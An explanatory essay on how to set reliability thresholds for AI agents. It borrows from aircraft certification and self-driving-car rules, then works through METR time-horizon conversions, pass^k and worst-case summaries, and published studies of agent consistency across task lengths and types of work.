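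For AI agents, the percentile should likewise depend on whether the rest of the system can absorb a failure. If tests catch a coding agent's bad fixes and an engineer then takes over those tasks, the agent is like one of several structural members sharing a load. The same agent working unchecked on a live database is like a single member carrying the whole load, and it should face a much stricter threshold even if the tasks are identical.

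The 99% and 90% figures do not carry over to AI agents. With a 90% design value, up to a tenth of the pieces may be weaker than the manufacturer assumed, but they won't break unless the load is also unusually high, whereas an agent with a 90% success rate fails on a tenth of its attempts. A company that used section 25.613 to justify a 10% failure rate would be far less cautious than the aircraft manufacturer.

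As an exception to this rule, a manufacturer may assume a higher strength if it tests a specimen from each item before use. The same reasoning supports checking every result an agent produces, because a check gives the company information about that particular result that the agent's overall success rate can't provide.

### Self-driving cars: as good as which driver?

Comparing a machine with the people who already do the job avoids picking an arbitrary number, but it requires deciding which people to compare it with. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make the roads safer overall. Matching those drivers is much harder than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones.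 The Act gives no crash rate for a careful and competent driver, and ordinary crash statistics do not contain one.

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep themselves in lane while the driver attends to something else. It largely avoids the problem by considering one situation at a time. The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and for some situations the regulation defines "preventable" with a formula. If a slower car cuts in, and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the system must avoid hitting it whenever the time to collision is more than

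v/12 + 0.35 seconds

where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. The formula describes a car that starts to brake after 0.35 seconds and slows by 6 metres per second every second. At a difference of 10 metres per second (36 km/h), the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres.

A tester can apply such a rule on a track in an afternoon, without estimating how often people crash. But the rule works only for situations that somebody thought to include. A company could write similar rules for an agent, such as requiring it to ask before following an instruction that could mean deleting either one folder or the whole drive. These rules would supplement a success rate, because an agent could follow all of them and still fail at most of its work.

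Crash data include situations that nobody listed in advance. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025) is a peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at the robotaxi company Waymo. It compares the crash rates of Waymo's vehicles, driving without a human at the wheel up to January 2025, with those of human-driven vehicles of the same type, in the same places and on the same types of road.

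Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates of crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a suspected serious injury or death. Injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections showed the largest reduction, at 96% (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less frequent. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more frequent, though the study could have missed a real increase in the rarer types.

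These differences are large, and errors in the comparison seem unlikely to explain all of them. But Waymo's own researchers chose the benchmark, and the company supplied the mileage. Police records miss many minor crashes by human drivers, so part of the comparison depends on an estimate of how many they miss. The benchmark also includes careless drivers, so beating it does not show that the cars meet the British standard.

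The data also cover too few miles to measure the death rate well. The United States has roughly one death per 80 million miles driven, so fewer than one would be expected in 56.7 million miles of average human driving. A lower injury rate makes a lower death rate likely, but a car could avoid most small collisions and still have a rare fault that kills people.

### Where AI agents differ

Unlike a bearing, an AI agent may change after it is tested, because its supplier can replace the model and the company keeps changing the instructions and tools. After any modification to an aircraft, the FAA expects the manufacturer at least to assess whether the existing safety analysis still applies. The result may be a short statement or a completely new analysis. A company can do the same for an agent by recording the exact version of everything it tested and deciding in advance which changes require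 a new test. A different model should always require one, while a corrected spelling mistake in the instructions might need only a few trial runs. Waymo also updates its software, so its 56.7 million miles of evidence come from a series of versions, and the latest version drove only some of those miles.

Operating conditions are also harder to define for agents. The FAA judges a system within the flight conditions the aircraft is approved for, and ISO's bearing lives assume normal operation and leave out wear and corrosion. An agent has no such limits unless the company sets them, by restricting it to certain repositories, tools and kinds of request and sending everything else to a person. The threshold then applies to conditions the company may be able to reproduce in a test.

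When a new system doesn't have enough data, the FAA allows manufacturers to start with extra precautions and relax them as they gather evidence from service, for example by inspecting less often. This approach suits AI agents well. An engineer could read every result for the first few months and then only a sample, as long as they go back to reading every result whenever the model changes.

The engineer's review needs scrutiny too. The FAA does not think it feasible to quantify how often pilots make mistakes. A manufacturer may rely on the crew to deal with a failure only if the warning works, the crew will recognise it, and they can respond in time without an excessive workload. A review by an engineer who approves 200 changes a day, with no sign of which ones are risky, would not meet those conditions.

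The biggest difference is in how failures coincide. Aircraft designers multiply small probabilities, but only after looking for anything that could make two systems fail at once, including a shared design error. Multiplying an agent's failure rates is much less safe. The example agent fails on half of its first attempts and can never do a third of the tasks, so all ten attempts would fail on that third. If its attempts were independent, all ten would fail on only about one task in 1,000.

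If a second copy of the same model reviews the first copy's work, it may miss the first copy's errors. By the FAA's definition, the error and the failure to catch it would count as a single failure unless the company could show that they were independent. A company that followed this rule would not let the two copies delete customer data on their own. It could keep a backup that neither copy has permission to change, and regularly test that staff can restore the data from it.

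## Choosing a success level and the task length it allows

A success level means little until the company using an AI agent says what task length it applies to, because the same agent may fail nearly all ten-hour tasks and be dependable at half-hour ones. The company can therefore make the agent more reliable by giving it shorter tasks, as well as by improving it or adding a backup. Aircraft engineers have only the last two options for a hydraulic system, because it has to last the whole flight.

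METR's time horizon links a success rate to the length of task an agent can complete at that rate. METR publishes horizons at 50% and 80%, but an agent that works unchecked usually needs a higher success rate than either. Extending METR's curve to 99% is simple arithmetic, but the resulting horizon can easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

### From human times to a curve

METR starts by timing people on each task, typically about four software engineers, according to Nguyen and Fithian. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. In the January note for METR, the researcher estimates that ordinary averages would make the human times about 25% longer. METR had no usable timings for 29% of its 228 tasks, so it used an expert's estimate for those.

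METR then runs the agent on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve assumes that the logarithm of the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) falls in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises. The success rate on tasks of length *t* is then

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, and the slope β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1, doubling the task length halves the odds of success. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would succeed on 67% of five-hour tasks and 33% of twenty-hour tasks.

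To find the task length at which the agent succeeds with probability *p*, turn the formula round:

t_p = h((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)

For 80%, (1 − p)/p is a quarter, so with β = 1 the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons of 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50% fit this almost exactly. A smaller β widens the gap. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 5.5, which implies a β of about 0.8.

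The fit treats the human times as exact, but they are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 if all the human times were wrong in the same direction by about as much as one person typically differs from another. METR also leaves out failed human attempts, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. But when someone gives up after six hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer, and counting such attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A company that times its own engineers on its own tasks can avoid some of this uncertainty.

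### Why METR leads with 50%

Ord explains that METR made 50% its main level because the horizon at that level is the easiest to estimate robustly. In the formula, (1 − p)/p equals 1 at 50%, and 1 raised to any power is 1, so the slope has no effect on the conversion. A slope of 0.8 instead of 1 makes the horizon 1.4 times shorter at 80% and 3.2 times shorter at 99%.

The success level also had almost no effect on METR's estimate of how fast agents were improving, which was its main question. In the original data, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213.

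For a company deciding what to delegate, a 50% horizon is mainly useful for comparing agents. An agent with twice the horizon of another may still need more than half the supervision. METR's researcher expects agents that need fewer interventions to fail in more complex ways, so each intervention would take a person longer.

An 80% level is closer to what supervised work requires, but METR measures it less well. The researcher calls it "kind of an afterthought/robustness check". The curve has only two parameters, *h* and β, and results at every task length affect both, so an agent that improves on long tasks can get a shorter 80% horizon.

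Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of 7.5-minute, one-hour and eight-hour tasks, and an agent succeeds on 90%, 50% and 10% of them. The curve fits these results perfectly, with a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. A new version of the agent succeeds on 30% of the eight-hour tasks and does as well as before on the others. Its 50% horizon rises to 1 hour 41 minutes, but its 80% horizon falls to 13 minutes. The better results on long tasks flatten the curve, so it now predicts 86% success on the shortest tasks, although the agent still succeeds on 90% of them.

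Something like this may have happened with real models. In the figures that tdo relays, xAI's Grok 4 had a longer 50% horizon than OpenAI's o3, at 1 hour 50 minutes against 1 hour 32 minutes. But o3 and Claude 4 Opus held the record for the 80% horizon before GPT-5, at 20 minutes. Grok 4 may have been less reliable on short tasks, or its better results on long tasks may have flattened its fitted curve and so lowered its 80% horizon. A buyer who cared about short tasks would have needed the success rates on those tasks.

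METR's researcher would prefer a more flexible curve, such as a spline, which can bend in several places, but METR had too few tasks to fit many more parameters for each agent. Nguyen and Fithian avoided this problem by fitting one shape to all 26 models at once. They also tested a simpler change, first tried at METR, that keeps the straight line but gives every model the same slope. On 11 of 12 measures, the shared slope was better than METR's separate slopes at predicting results left out of the fit.

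If all agents have the same slope, each one's 80% horizon is its 50% horizon multiplied by the same constant, and the two levels rank agents identically. The shared slope works well, which suggests that many of the differences in METR's ratios of 80% to 50% horizons are noise. A company should be wary of choosing one agent over another because its published 80% horizon is a few minutes longer.

### What a higher level costs

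Ord's constant-hazard model gives a simpler conversion with no slope to estimate:

t_p = h × ln(1/p) / ln 2

This model puts the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon at a seventh and the 99% horizon at a seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99%, divides the task length by about ten. The model fitted METR's early results roughly as well as the logistic curve, with one parameter instead of two. A plausible explanation for the model is that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any of them fails the whole task.

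Ord found that the people METR timed did not fit this pattern. They succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard rate would imply about 6% success at 12 hours, but their success rate was above 20%. People might be better than AI agents at recovering from earlier mistakes. Ord also pointed out that the difference may arise because the data pooled people of different ability.

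Later analyses, including Ord's own, found that AI agents deviate from the pattern too. Zhao reports that Hamilton (2026) fitted the Weibull curve, the one engineers use for bearings, and found shapes between 0.6 and 0.9 for state-of-the-art models and about 0.37 for humans. For a Weibull curve with shape *e*, the conversion becomes

t_p = h × (ln(1/p) / ln 2)^(1/e)

Take an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours. The task length it can handle at higher levels depends on which curve is right:

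| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3 h 13 min | 91 min | 8.7 min |
| Weibull, shape 0.9 | 2 h 50 min | 74 min | 5.4 min |
| Logistic, β = 1 | 2 h 30 min | 67 min | 6.1 min |
| Logistic, β = 0.8 | 1 h 46 min | 38 min | 1.9 min |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 1 h 31 min | 26 min | 31 seconds |

The longest and shortest estimates differ by a factor of about two at 80%, 3.5 at 90% and 17 at 99%.

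Results on short tasks could in principle show which curve is right, but it would take many tasks because the predicted success rates are close. On 8.7-minute tasks, the constant-hazard model predicts 99% success, the logistic curve with β = 0.8 predicts 96.7%, and the Weibull curve with shape 0.6 predicts 94.7%. These differences still matter to a company that delegates 1,000 such tasks a month. It would expect 10 failures a month if the constant-hazard model is right, 33 if the logistic curve is right, and 53 if the Weibull curve is right.

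Estimates of the slope differ even for a single agent. METR's original figures for GPT-5 imply a β of about 0.8, while Zhao's fit to METR's data from that period gives 1.11. With the same 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, the 99% horizon would be about half a minute by the first estimate and just over two minutes by the second. Zhao weighted the tasks differently, and METR's figures predate its correction of a mistake in regularisation, a penalty that pulls fitted parameters towards zero. According to METR (2026), that correction alone cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and the results are becoming more sensitive to such choices as fewer tasks remain that agents can't do.

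### What the curve cannot show about a single task

People may too readily use the same curves to draw conclusions about what happens during a task. If an agent's hazard rate falls as it works, an engineer should check it early and can then leave it alone, whereas a rising rate calls for more frequent checks towards the end. A Weibull shape parameter below 1 seems to support checking early.

The success curve's Weibull shape, β, doesn't show how the hazard changes within a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Zhao proves that, with a suitable spread of difficulty between tasks, any within-task Weibull shape *w* equal to or greater than β gives exactly the same curve. An agent with β = 0.8 could have a falling hazard (*w* = 0.8), a constant one (*w* = 1) or a steeply rising one (*w* = 2). If the agent attempts each task only once, adding more tasks can't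 distinguish these cases.

The two published horizons provide a quick check of β. If the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, β is below 1 and the curve doesn't determine whether the hazard rises or falls. If it is more than a quarter, β is above 1 and, within Zhao's model, the hazard must rise. METR's original figures and Zhao's fit put GPT-5 on opposite sides of this threshold.

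Repeated attempts at the same task add information, because they show how much of the variation comes from differences between tasks. To succeed twice, an agent has to survive a task's total hazard twice. That is as hard as succeeding once at a task with double the total hazard. If the hazard is constant, the harder task is twice as long. If *w* = 2, it is only 1.41 times as long. So the pass^2 curve, the chance that both of two attempts succeed, is the ordinary curve shifted along the time axis:

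pass^2(t) = S(2^(1/w) × t)

For an agent with a ten-hour horizon and β = 0.8, the chance of two successes on a ten-hour task is 33% if *w* = 0.8, 36% if the hazard is constant and 43% if *w* = 2. The single-attempt success rate is 50% in all three cases.

When Zhao applied this method to METR's repeated runs, none of the main analyses showed a falling hazard. For models with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes, the estimates pointed to a rising hazard in all five cases in METR's older data and nine of ten in the newer data. But when the newer analysis is restricted to tasks that METR had timed people doing, none of the ten estimates clearly points to a rising hazard. The method also assumes that, apart from length, long tasks have the same spread of difficulty as short ones. Neither result is a sound basis for an engineer's schedule of checks.

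Repeated runs also don't remove the need to assume that a long task starts out as easy as a short one. This assumption failed in Zhao's step-by-step experiments, where at each step the model multiplied its last result by one number from a list and added another. The model attempted the 24-step and 48-step versions of each of 100 problems eight times.

On the 24 shared steps, the model did worse in the longer version on 65 problems, equally well on 18 and better on 17, so a few odd problems don't explain the drop in accuracy. Across three sets of problems, accuracy on the shared steps fell by 9.5 to 15.5 percentage points. A second model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, was nearly perfect on short chains, so Zhao tested it on chains of 48 and 96 steps. Its accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 points lower in the longer chain.

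When Qwen3-8B had to do only 24 steps, the longer lists lowered its score on those steps by 11.5 points. Asking it to do all 48 steps made little further difference. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists lowered the score by 17 points and asking for more steps lowered it by another 11, though part of the second drop may come from runs that never produced a readable answer.

Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task. The model's error rate returned to about what it was on short tasks. This suggests that splitting a long job can help if someone verifies the result of the first part before the second begins, because the agent then starts afresh with less to read. The evidence is weaker for software work, where the second half of a job often depends on much more from the first half than a single number.

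A company can run a similar test on its own agent without the mathematics. It could pick a step that every bug-fixing task includes, such as identifying the faulty function, and record whether the agent gets it right. To find out whether a longer task makes the early part of the work harder, it could give the agent the same bug twice, once with an instruction to stop after that step and once as part of a larger job.

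### Where METR's horizons stand

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, roughly twice as fast as in METR's original 2025 study.

A 50% horizon of 27 hours converts to an 80% horizon of roughly 8.7 hours under the constant-hazard model, or 6.8 hours (β = 1) to 4.8 hours (β = 0.8) under the logistic curve. These horizons are calculated from the 50% figure, so they also carry its uncertainty, in addition to the uncertainty about which model to use.

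That uncertainty can be very large for a model near the limit of what a test can measure. In March, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) says not to take the 12 hours literally, because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long those tasks take humans. If β was between 0.8 and 1, the model's 80% horizon could have been from about 1 to 16 hours.

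The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR (2026) enlarged its test suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but varied only the treatment of human times and kept the tasks the same. November's doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is not evidence of a slowdown from January's 89 days, because METR had changed the tasks again.

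A company can use the doubling time to estimate how long it might wait for a higher success level at the same task length. With METR's original doubling time of seven months, Ord calculated that agents would take about four years to go from succeeding on half of the tasks of a given length to succeeding on 99% of them. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the constant-hazard model gives a wait of about 22 months, and the logistic curve with β = 0.8 gives 30 months. Both of these estimates assume that the curve keeps its shape as the horizon grows, but nobody has measured success rates near 99% well enough to know whether it does.

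### How far to extend the curve

Extending a curve to 99% is risky even if the slope is right, because the curve assumes that success approaches 100% as tasks get shorter. Suppose the true success rate follows the logistic curve with β = 1 and a ten-hour horizon, except that 2% of tasks at every length are impossible or have a faulty success test. The 50% horizon falls from 10 hours to 9.6, the 80% horizon from 2 hours 30 minutes to 2 hours 15, and the 90% horizon from 67 minutes to 53. There is no 99% horizon, because the agent can't exceed 98%.

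A 98% ceiling on success like this would be hard to see in METR's data and would hardly affect METR's conclusions, but it would matter a great deal to a company that had used the fitted curve to promise its customers 99% reliability. Even without faulty tasks, an agent that misreads one instruction in fifty has the same ceiling, and shorter tasks won't raise it unless the instructions also become clearer.

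Nguyen and Fithian found another reason for caution about tasks of the length that a 99% horizon tends to give. When they let the curve bend, the difficulty of METR's tasks for AI models hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, although it rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

A company that cuts half-hour tasks down to three minutes may therefore gain much less than the straight line predicts. With β = 1 and a ten-hour horizon, the line predicts 95.2% success at 30 minutes and 99.5% at three minutes, a tenfold reduction in failures. If three-minute tasks are almost as hard for the agent as half-hour ones, most of those failures will remain. The flat stretch may be specific to METR's tasks, but a company that relies on the straight line assumes that its own tasks have no such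 stretch.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon. It says that an accurate one would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort it. A METR researcher estimates that each band of task lengths would need about 300 very diverse tasks, with far fewer than 1% of them mislabelled.

METR expects horizons at higher success levels to follow a similar trend to those at 50% and 80%. That is a reasonable forecast of growth, since an agent that gets better at hard tasks usually gets better at easy ones. But it doesn't establish how long the 99% horizon is today, which a company needs to know before it delegates anything.

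An 80% horizon is usable as a first estimate if the test had plenty of tasks near that length and they resemble the company's own. The choice of curve alone could still make it wrong by a factor of two. The fitted curve also averages over tasks of the same length, and Zhao cites an analysis in which predicting success on a typical task instead changes the 80% horizon by a factor of about ten. At 90%, the curve is useful for little beyond choosing which task lengths to test.

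If the company needs 99% success, it should measure the agent's success rate directly rather than rely on the curve. If its agent has a ten-hour horizon, it could start with tasks of a minute or two, near the cautious end of the table, and move to longer ones only while the failure rate stays at or below 1%. If the agent fails on 3% of even the shortest tasks, shortening them further probably won't be enough, and the company would do better to find out what the failures have in common.

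## Typical or worst-case performance

An agent that fails on 3% of its attempts may fail every time on three tasks in a hundred, or occasionally on all of them. The average success rate combines differences in difficulty between tasks with differences between attempts at the same task.

The example agent always succeeds on 30 of its 90 tasks, never succeeds on 30, and succeeds half the time on the rest. Two-thirds of the variance in its results comes from differences between tasks and one-third from differences between attempts. A "coin-flip agent", with a 50% chance of success on every task, has the same average success rate, but all of its variance comes from differences between attempts.

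### Cautious summaries can disagree

| Summary | Example agent | Coin-flip agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Success rate on the median task | 50% | 50% |
| 10th percentile over tasks | 0% | 50% |
| Average over the worst tenth of tasks | 0% | 50% |
| pass^5 | 34% | 3% |

The last row is the chance that all five attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. For the example agent it is

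(30 × 1 + 30 × 0 + 30 × (½)^5) / 90 = 30.9/90 = 34%

and for the coin-flip agent it is (½)^5, or 3%.

The last three rows are all cautious summaries, but they rank the agents differently. The coin-flip agent scores higher at the 10th percentile because it has some chance of success on every task, while the example agent scores higher on pass^5 because it can repeat its successes. So a company that asks for good "worst-case performance" has to say whether it means the worst tasks or the worst attempts.

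The median success rate across tasks can be high even when an agent always fails nearly half of them. If an agent always succeeds on 51 tasks out of 100 and never on the other 49, its median success rate is 100%. A low percentile can also miss failures, though on fewer tasks. If an agent succeeds on 95% of attempts at each of 91 tasks and never on the other nine, its 10th percentile is 95%. Its average over the worst ten tasks is 9.5%, which makes the failures obvious. In finance, this kind of average over the worst cases is called expected shortfall.

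pass^k applies to repeated attempts at the same task, such as a report that the agent has to produce every night. It does not give the chance of completing k different tasks. If a customer sends five unrelated tasks, drawn at random from a large backlog with the same mix as the 90, either agent completes all five only 3% of the time. The choice of k should also match the job. As k grows, the example agent's pass^k levels off at 33%, while the coin-flip agent's is already down to one in a thousand at k = 10.

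When each attempt either succeeds or fails, the worst of five attempts is a success only if all five are, so "worst of five" is the same as pass^5. The two differ when some failures cost more than others. Suppose that out of 1,000 attempts, 950 cost nothing to put right, 40 cost $50 each and ten cost $5,000 each:

- The average cost is $52.
- The 95th percentile is zero, since 95% of attempts cost nothing.
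- The worst 5% of attempts cost $1,040 on average.
- The most expensive of five attempts costs about $250 on average, and the most expensive of 50 about $2,000.

If the ten worst failures cost $50,000 each instead, the 95th percentile would still be zero, but the average over the worst 5% would rise to $10,040. The worst-of-k figure depends heavily on k, so it is of little use unless k is the number of attempts the company expects to make.

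### Why the worst tasks look worse than they are

Worst-case performance is harder to measure than average performance. Say an agent has an 80% success rate on every task, and a company runs it five times on each. By chance alone, the agent will succeed at most twice on about 6% of tasks. Its measured 10th-percentile success rate will be about 60%, and its worst tenth of tasks will seem to average 47%, although no task is harder than any other. The company can avoid this by using one set of attempts to find the worst tasks and a new set to measure the agent's success rate on them.

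Faulty tasks distort low percentiles even more. If the success test rejects every answer on more than a tenth of tasks, the 10th percentile of per-task success rates is zero for any agent. A person should therefore attempt the lowest-scoring tasks to check that they can be passed before evaluators attribute the low scores to the agent.

When the number of attempts is limited, raising each task's measured success rate to the power k overestimates pass^k. Zhao describes the usual unbiased method, which is to calculate the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain no failure. If an agent succeeds in nine of ten attempts at a task, 126 of the 252 possible groups of five contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^5 is 50%. Raising 0.9 to the fifth power would give 59%.

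For the agent that succeeded 10, 10, 10, 9, 9, 8, 7, 5, 2 and 0 times in ten attempts at each of ten tasks, this method gives a pass^5 of 43%. Raising the agent's 70% average to the fifth power gives only 17%, because that calculation leaves out the differences between tasks.

The margin of error also has to account separately for variation between tasks and variation between attempts at the same task. METR calculates its confidence intervals by resampling families of related tasks, then tasks within them, then attempts, so it doesn't treat six attempts at one task as attempts at six tasks. If the example agent's 90 tasks are a random sample from a backlog, making six attempts at each instead of one narrows the average's margin of error by only 15%. For the coin-flip agent, it would narrow by 59%.

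### How often attempts agree

Real agents fall between the example agent and the coin-flip agent. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a τ-bench result for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts at the benchmark's retail tasks, and it succeeded on all eight attempts for 25% of the tasks. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, that 25% would have been about 2%.

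METR's data show the same thing over a much wider range of tasks, with all attempts agreeing in 83% of model-task pairs. To account for this, Nguyen and Fithian let repeated attempts be correlated in one of their statistical models. That model gives less weight to extra attempts at the same task, since they mostly repeat earlier results.

This agreement most likely arises because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. However, attempts that METR launched together might also have failed together because of a shared technical fault. Zhao tested for such faults by comparing pairs of attempts launched in the same batch with pairs from different batches. In METR's newer data, the estimated extra correlation within a batch was −0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.18 to 0.09). This is weak evidence against shared faults, because the test would usually have missed a true extra correlation of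 0.1.

Merlet Echavarría (2026) expressed the effect of requiring consistency in terms of task length. According to Zhao, the 50% time horizon in METR's data is on average 2.33 to 2.39 times shorter when four attempts must all succeed than when one must. An agent with a ten-hour horizon would have about a 50% chance of succeeding on all four attempts at tasks of about 4.2 hours.

If all tasks of a given length were equally hard and the success curve had a slope of 1, the horizon would be 5.3 times shorter, or just under two hours. If the agent always succeeded or always failed on each task, the horizon wouldn't shrink at all. The actual figure is well between the two, so a company that raised the average success rate to the fourth power would underestimate how reliably the agent handles repeated work.

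### The typical task and the average over tasks

The term "80% time horizon" is also ambiguous because tasks of the same length differ. It could mean the length at which the agent has an 80% chance of succeeding on a typical task, or the length at which it succeeds on 80% of all tasks.

Suppose that most tasks follow the logistic curve with a slope of 1 and a ten-hour horizon, but one task in four is as hard for the agent as a task ten times longer. On a typical one-hour task, the agent has a 91% chance of success. Over all one-hour tasks, its success rate is 81%, because the hard quarter pulls the average down. The gap between the horizons widens as the success level rises:

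| Success level | Horizon for a typical task | Horizon for the average over tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 h | 6 h 8 min |
| 80% | 2 h 30 min | 63 min |
| 90% | 67 min | 24 min |

The gap may be much larger in METR's data. The tenfold difference in 80% horizons that Zhao cites comes from an item-response model, a method from exam scoring that estimates question difficulty and candidate ability together. In this model, tasks that take people the same time vary widely in difficulty. The exact factor is uncertain because some of this variation probably comes from errors in the human times.

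Nguyen and Fithian define the time horizon by average performance across tasks, which is the figure a company needs if it will give the agent any task of a given length. The horizon for a typical task is useful only to a company that can keep unusually hard tasks away from the agent. A supplier could honestly quote either figure, so a buyer should ask which one it is.

### Scoring consistency separately

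Because two agents with the same average can behave so differently, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University propose scoring reliability separately from accuracy. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted GAIA's 165 tasks, which involve web browsing, handling files and several steps of reasoning, and the 26 sound airline tasks in τ-bench. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero where possible.

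They score the consistency of outcomes as

C = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A task scores 1 if the five attempts all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if one differs from the rest, and 0.04 if they split three to two. With a very large number of attempts, the example agent would score 0.67 and the coin-flip agent 0. With only five attempts per task, they would score about 0.73 and 0.2, because a few coin flips often agree by luck.

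Rabanser and colleagues also scored how well the models handled rephrased instructions and technical faults, and how well their stated confidence matched their results. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Confidence scores became more accurate, but outcomes remained inconsistent. The group's online summary, Princeton's *Key Findings*, describes the gap between pass@k and pass^k as substantial for every model.

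The difference from the 83% agreement in METR's data is probably due to the mix of tasks. METR's tasks take anywhere from seconds to many hours, so a large share must be far too easy or far too hard for any given model, and repeated attempts at those tasks will have the same outcome. GAIA and τ-bench probably have more tasks near the limit of what the models can do.

The consistency score depends on accuracy more than it appears to. An agent with the same success rate *p* on every task would score 0.64 at *p* = 10%, 0 at 50%, and 0.64 again at 90%. An agent that improved from 10% to 50% would therefore score as less consistent. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task. Another possible explanation is that the smaller models failed more consistently. The score's dependence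 on accuracy could also hide some of the progress over the 24 months. For a company that wants repeatable successes, pass^k is a better measure because repeated failures don't raise it.

Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score by multiplying the chance of a violation by the average severity of violations, then subtracting the result from one. Low, medium and high severity count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. They keep this score out of overall reliability so that averaging can't hide rare violations, but the score is itself an average. An agent with one high-severity violation in 100 tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent with four low-severity ones. Their advice to treat any decline in safety as a hard constraint is sound, but a company should apply it to the list of violations as well as the score.

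### Does reliability need its own measure?

One objection to measuring reliability separately is that it will improve anyway as models become more capable, since a model that succeeds every time is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep making harder benchmarks. Until models are perfect, two with equal accuracy can differ in whether they fail on the same tasks each time. If a model fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, its users can add safeguards for those tasks, which they can't do if the failures keep changing.

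The reply is convincing for an agent with a 50% success rate, whose pass^5 could be anywhere from 3% to 50%. It becomes less convincing as the success rate rises. At 99%, pass^5 must be between 95% and 99%, so measuring it separately adds little. But the average still wouldn't show whether the failures all affected the same customers.

Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool shouldn't give the same ideas every time, and an agent that varies its approach may get past an obstacle that would stop a more rigid one. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can weight each measure to suit their work, or leave it out. That is reasonable, but it weakens the case for a single overall score, since the score might improve entirely because of a measure that a given company doesn't need.

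The study is also limited by its use of only one set of agent software for each benchmark and its reliance on a language model to judge safety. The researchers note that a temperature of zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the best-performing settings. They also corrected an error in the consistency calculation after an earlier preprint, so figures from that preprint may be wrong.

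### How length and type of work change the ranking

Khanal and colleagues tested whether the best model on short tasks is also the best on long ones. They built 396 tasks, 33 for each combination of three types of work and four ranges of estimated human completion time. Ten open models attempted each task three times with each of two sets of agent software, for a total of 23,392 completed attempts. With the simpler software, the average single-attempt success rate fell from 76% on tasks of up to five minutes to 52% on tasks of two hours or more.

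The decline depended heavily on the type of work. This table gives the average score with partial credit for completed subtasks:

| Type of work | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | 2 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Document processing tasks got only slightly harder as they got longer. Khanal and colleagues explain that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight actions by an agent, such as reading or writing a file, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. Partial credit also needs care, because half a document may be useful, but half a database migration may be worse than none.

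Some models' average success rates hid large differences between the three types of work. On tasks longer than half an hour, Llama 3.3 70B succeeded on 45% of attempts overall, but on 68% in web research and only 12% in software engineering. Kimi K2.5 succeeded on about 80% in each type. A company can easily tell a web research task from a software task beforehand, so it could use Llama for web research and not for software engineering.

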